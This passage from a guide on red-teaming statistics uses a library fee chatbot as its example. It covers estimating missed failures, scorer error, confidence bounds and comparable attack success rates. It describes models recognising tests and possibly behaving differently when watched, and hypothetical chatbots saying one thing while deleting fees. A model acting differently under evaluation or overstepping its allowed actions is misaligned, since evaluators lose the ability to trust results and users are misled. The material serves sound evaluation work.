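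Every update to the scorer also makes scores from different rounds harder to compare. If the library's old scorer flagged 4% of replies for breaking the fee rule and the new one flags 6%, the chatbot may have got worse or the scorer may have got better. The library can find out which by saving the replies from every round and rescoring the old replies with the new scorer.

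## Estimating what the loop missed and reporting the result

When the last round ends, the library has a list of confirmed failures and a much larger set of unread conversations. Failures can be missing from the list for four reasons, and each needs its own check.

| Kind of miss | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A question that nobody asked | The chatbot cancels fees for readers who write in Welsh, but the questioner writes only in English | A different questioner, or readers' own messages |
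| An unsafe reply that the scorer passed | "Consider it sorted" | People reading a random sample of unflagged conversations |
| Behaviour outside the scorer's categories | The chatbot says that only staff can cancel fees, then deletes the fee from the reader's account | A check of the account |
| A target that recognises the test | The chatbot keeps the rule in tests and breaks it with readers | Tests that the target can't tell from real use |

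### Sampling the unflagged conversations

Suppose the library runs 10,000 conversations. The scorer flags 300, and staff confirm 240 of those. Staff then draw 500 at random from the 9,700 unflagged conversations and find a broken promise in five. Five in 500 is 1%, and 1% of 9,700 is 97, so the library has probably missed about 97 failures, which correcting the flags for precision would not have revealed. Its estimated recall is

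240 / (240 + 97) = 71%.

An estimate based on only five cases is imprecise. The exact 95% confidence interval for the missed share runs from about 0.33% to 2.3%. At the lower rate, a sample of 500 would contain five or more failures only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper rate it would contain five or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The library may therefore have missed between 32 and 225 failures, which would put its recall between 52% and 88%. If staff read 2,000 conversations and found 20 failures, the range for missed failures would narrow to between 59 and 149.

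Mistakes by the readers matter more here than for flagged replies. If they wrongly mark one safe conversation in 200 as a failure, a sample of 500 will produce two or three false findings, which is about half of the five. A second person should check every failure found this way.

Staff could find more failures per hour by reading the conversations on which several scorers disagree. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight scorers on the same 1,040 replies to attacks, and one of the researchers labelled every reply. All eight scorers passed 918 replies and all eight flagged ten. They disagreed on the other 112, which contained 39 of the 48 replies that the researcher labelled harmful. At most three harmful replies were among the 918 that all eight passed, because one of the scorers, Llama Guard 3, missed only three in total.

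If staff sample doubtful cases at a higher rate than the rest, the estimate must weight each group's failure rate by the group's size. Suppose the library's scorers disagree on 700 unflagged conversations and agree on 9,000. Staff read 250 from each group and find 25 failures in the first and one in the second. The estimate is 10% of 700 plus 0.4% of 9,000, or 106 missed failures. Treating the 500 conversations as a single random sample would give about 504.

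Of the 48 harmful replies in this experiment, the HarmBench classifier missed 21 and OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35. Yet the moderation tool gave a success rate of 5.6%, not far from the researcher's 4.6%, because it also flagged 45 replies that the researcher considered harmless. A scorer can therefore produce a plausible success rate even when most of the replies it flags are harmless. The counts depend on one person's labels and on two small, old Llama models, so they are weak evidence of how these scorers would do on a current target.

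### Behaviour outside the scorer's categories

OpenAI's moderation tool has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were replies to requests for content such as fake news. The same problem affects scorers for models that act through tools. Padmakumar and colleagues note that most content-safety datasets have few if any examples of malware or of private data being sent out, so they expect classifiers trained on those datasets to do poorly at detecting either.

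A random sample helps only if its reviewers can see the behaviour. Suppose the library gives its chatbot access to borrowers' accounts. A reviewer who reads only the chat would pass the reply "Only staff can cancel a fee" even if the chatbot had just deleted the fee. A reviewer could also record a deletion that never happened, if the chatbot tried to delete a fee and the accounts system blocked it.

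*GreyZone* (2026) describes tests of automated red-teaming services against complete applications and recommends checking the whole episode's outcome against an explicit criterion. In one case, error messages helped the attacking service refine its request, but the application never disclosed the password or key the service was trying to get, so it would have been wrong to count the application's cooperation as a success. For the library, the simplest check is to compare each account before and after the conversation.

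### Questions that nobody asked

Rereading the loop's output won't reveal a fault that the questioner never tested, and a questioner whose questions became less varied during training will miss more faults. A second questioner can help estimate roughly how many were missed.

Suppose the first questioner finds 20 distinct faults and the second finds 15, ten of which are on the first list. The second questioner has found half of the first one's faults. If it has also found half of all faults, its 15 imply a total of 30. The two lists together contain 25, which leaves about five unfound. This estimate is probably too low, since a fault that is easy for one questioner to find tends to be easy for the other. Two questioners trained from the same model might find nearly identical lists, which would make the search look complete when it isn't. The comparison would be more informative if the second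 questioner were a person or a model from another developer.

### Targets that recognise a test

Current models can often tell a test from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from a collection of 746, which included both tests and real use, and asked the models to tell them apart. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. Within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

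This measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, but the model may never consider the matter otherwise. On the other hand, a transcript that doesn't mention a test is weak evidence that the model hasn't noticed one. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without being asked only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

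The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites Aranguri and Bloom, who found that models which mention a test often behave more safely. That link need not be causal, because a crudely harmful request both looks like a test and is easy to refuse. One outside evaluator has already declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

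The library could mix its test conversations with real ones and ask the chatbot to identify the tests. The replies in both sets should come from the same chatbot, because Li and colleagues found that the model that wrote a transcript affects whether other models take it for a test. If the chatbot can't tell the sets apart even when asked, it is unlikely to be treating them differently, assuming it answers honestly. If it can, the library should rewrite its questions to be more like readers' messages and run the test again.

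### Search success and frequency in use

A trained questioner asks whatever works, and readers don't. Suppose that by the last round the library's chatbot breaks the rule in 60% of conversations that include a hospital story. If 0.5% of readers who ask about fees tell such a story, and the chatbot fails 0.1% of the others, the rate that readers meet is

0.005 × 60% + 0.995 × 0.1% = 0.4%.

The 60% would be a fair estimate only for readers who had learned the trick. Even fixed public tests differ from ordinary use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from the security firm APIsec, compared the requests in two such tests with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the test requests averaged a similarity of 0.18 to each other but only 0.057 to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the tests may be closer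 to what attackers write.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that optimisation can find failures too rare to occur in practice and can miss common ones if it searches in the wrong place. They propose forecasting from a small sample of questions instead. This requires the sample to resemble later questions.

Jones and colleagues use the probability that a given question will produce a failure, which the library could estimate by asking it 100 times. Most questions will have a probability near zero, so the risk lies mostly in the few worst ones, and a larger set of questions will usually contain a worse one. They found that −log(−log *p*) rises roughly in a straight line with log *n*, where *p* is the failure probability that only one question in *n* reaches. They fit the line to the ten worst questions in the sample and extend it to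 larger *n*.

In this invented example, the first two rows are measurements from the library and the others are forecasts based on it. On such a line, −log *p* shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in questions, and in this example it halves each time.

| Number of questions | −log *p* | Failure probability of the worst question |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 1% |
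| 10,000 | 2.3 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 1.15 | 32% |

The team tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes far less computation than sampling full replies. In a smaller experiment with sampled replies, the team forecast whether the worst question would succeed more than half the time, and 75% of those forecasts were correct.

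The models are old now, but the main limitation is that the forecast assumes later questions come from the same source as the sample. The team did not test what happens when attackers adapt. A forecast made from a trained questioner's output would apply only to more questions from that questioner, and only if its training had stopped.

### What zero findings support

If each case independently has a probability *p* of failing, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

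*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from −log 0.05, which is 2.996. If the library's staff had found no failures in their 500 unflagged conversations, the missed share could still have been as high as 0.6%, or 58 of the 9,700.

An upper bound on the failure rate doesn't show that a model never fails. By Kaur's calculations, finding no failures in 520 cases puts the bound at 0.57%, but a model that fails once in 1,000 cases would have a 59% chance of passing all 520. Reducing that chance to 5% would take nearly 3,000 cases.

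The cases also have to be independent, but questions made from the same template are not. A standard correction divides *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of questions per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten questions per template and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 questions count as about 526 independent ones, which raises the bound from 0.3% to roughly 0.57%.

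The rule doesn't apply to a trained questioner, which picks each question based on earlier results. Kaur counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, however many questions it contains. If the library's questioner asks 5,000 questions and finds no failures, the library can't claim a failure rate below 0.06%.

It can still learn something if it knows how good the questioner is. Kaur recommends running the same campaign against a reference model that is known to have the fault. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a campaign reports a failure when the fault is present, and *q*₀ the chance that it reports one when the model is acceptable. A campaign that finds nothing multiplies the odds that the fault is present by

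(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀).

With *q*₁ at 0.9 and *q*₀ at 0.1, this is 1/9, so a library that started at even odds would put the chance of a fault at 10%. With *q*₀ at 0.85, the chance would fall only to 40%, because the questioner reports failures in nearly every model and a clean result is therefore weak evidence. A high success rate alone does not make a questioner informative. The reference model must also resemble the real target. If only the real target recognises tests, *q*₁ will be too high and the clean result will look more reassuring than it should.

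### When two success rates are comparable

Two success rates are comparable if they cover the same goals, allow the same number of attempts, and use the same scorer and counting rule. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes published comparisons that do not meet these conditions.

In one comparison, a new attack succeeded on 89% of goals and a competing attack on 31%. The comparison counted 392 attempts at each goal for the new attack (eight replies under each of 49 settings) but only one for the other. An attack that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 392 independent attempts 98% of the time. The team also sent plain requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with its word choice set to be highly random, and at least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier study had reached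 88% on that model. The scorers were not identical, but the small gap suggests that much of the success came from repetition.

The goals need checking too, because a high success rate on requests that aren't clearly harmful is not evidence of an unsafe model. The earlier study's 160 "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed that study's ten requests about political activities and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case.

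Using the same scorer for both models is necessary but may not be enough. With recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and true failure rate α, the expected reported rate is

*r*α + *f*(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both fail half the time and the scorer is right on 80% of each model's replies. It reports 46% for one model and 60% for the other. Those figures imply a recall of 76% and a false-positive rate of 16% on the first model, and 90% and 30% on the second. A developer who has measured both error rates can recover the true rate as

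α = (reported rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*),

which gives 50% for both models.

Wan and colleagues found that two scorers ranked the same two models in opposite order. The success rates were 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3 with the HarmBench classifier, but 3.5% and 7.7% with OpenAI's moderation tool. With human labels, they were 4.2% and 5.0%, which is no clear difference. Many of the extra Llama 3 responses that the moderation tool flagged were refusals that mentioned bombs. The team recommends checking whether a comparison holds under more than one scorer.

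The rule for which ratings count as a success can change a result by itself. With one judge's ratings from 1 to 5, counting everything from 3 upwards gave a success rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%. Kaur describes another ambiguity, this one in Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. The card reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts, but the testers had sampled five responses per prompt, so readers can't calculate the share of harmful responses from those figures.

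Kaur estimates that even a well-matched comparison needs about 3,700 independent prompts per model to reliably detect a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

### What a report needs

In a preliminary review of nine public safety documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both an exact count of harmful cases and an exact total. A usable report needs those two numbers and several others.

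| Item | Error it exposes |
|---|---|
| The rule, with examples of borderline replies | Two people or scorers counting different things |
| The goals, and the source of the questions | Untested faults, and search results presented as rates in use |
| Attempts per goal, including restarts | Success that comes from repetition |
| Exact counts, and whether they count goals, conversations or replies | One kind of rate passing for another |
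| The scorer's version, threshold and direction | A change in the scorer that looks like a change in the target |
| How many flags people checked and confirmed | False alarms counted as failures |
| How many unflagged cases people sampled, and what they found | Missed failures counted as safe replies |
| How testers checked actions taken with tools | Harm that leaves no trace in the text |
| Whether the target can tell the tests from real use | Good behaviour that may be limited to tests |
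| The questioner's results on a model with a known fault | A weak questioner mistaken for a safe target |
| The data used to choose the final version, and the held-out scorer | A lucky or over-optimised version |

Suppose the library publishes this claim: "In 10,000 test conversations, our chatbot broke the fee rule only 3% of the time, down from 12% last year. It never revealed another reader's loans, so the risk of that is below 0.03%."

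The 3% figure comes from the 300 conversations the scorer flagged. Staff confirmed 240 of these and estimate that the scorer missed another 97, so a better estimate is 337 conversations, or 3.4%, with a range of 2.7% to 4.7%. This rate applies to the questioner's conversations, not to those of readers.

Last year's 12% was the share of goals on which the chatbot failed at least once in 20 attempts. If failures were independent and equally likely on every goal, that would mean a 0.64% failure rate per attempt, so the chatbot may have got worse. The library had also changed its scorer, so no firm conclusion is possible.

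The 0.03% comes from dividing 3 by 10,000, even though a trained questioner chose the questions. When the library ran the same questioner against a copy of the chatbot altered to reveal loans, it found the fault in only two of ten campaigns. Its failure to find a leak in the real chatbot is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

The library needs a sample of readers' conversations before it can make claims about them. Its staff read 1,500 chosen at random from a month's trial, checked the accounts as well as the replies, and found six broken promises and no revealed loans. The corrected claim would read: "Our questioner got the chatbot to break the fee rule in an estimated 3.4% of 10,000 conversations (95% range 2.7% to 4.7%). We can't compare this with last year's figure, which counted goals and used a different scorer. In a random sample of 1,500 readers' conversations, the chatbot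 broke the rule in 0.4% (95% range 0.15% to 0.87%). It revealed no loans in that sample, which puts the 95% upper bound for ordinary use at 0.2%. We don't know how it would respond to someone determined to get another reader's records."
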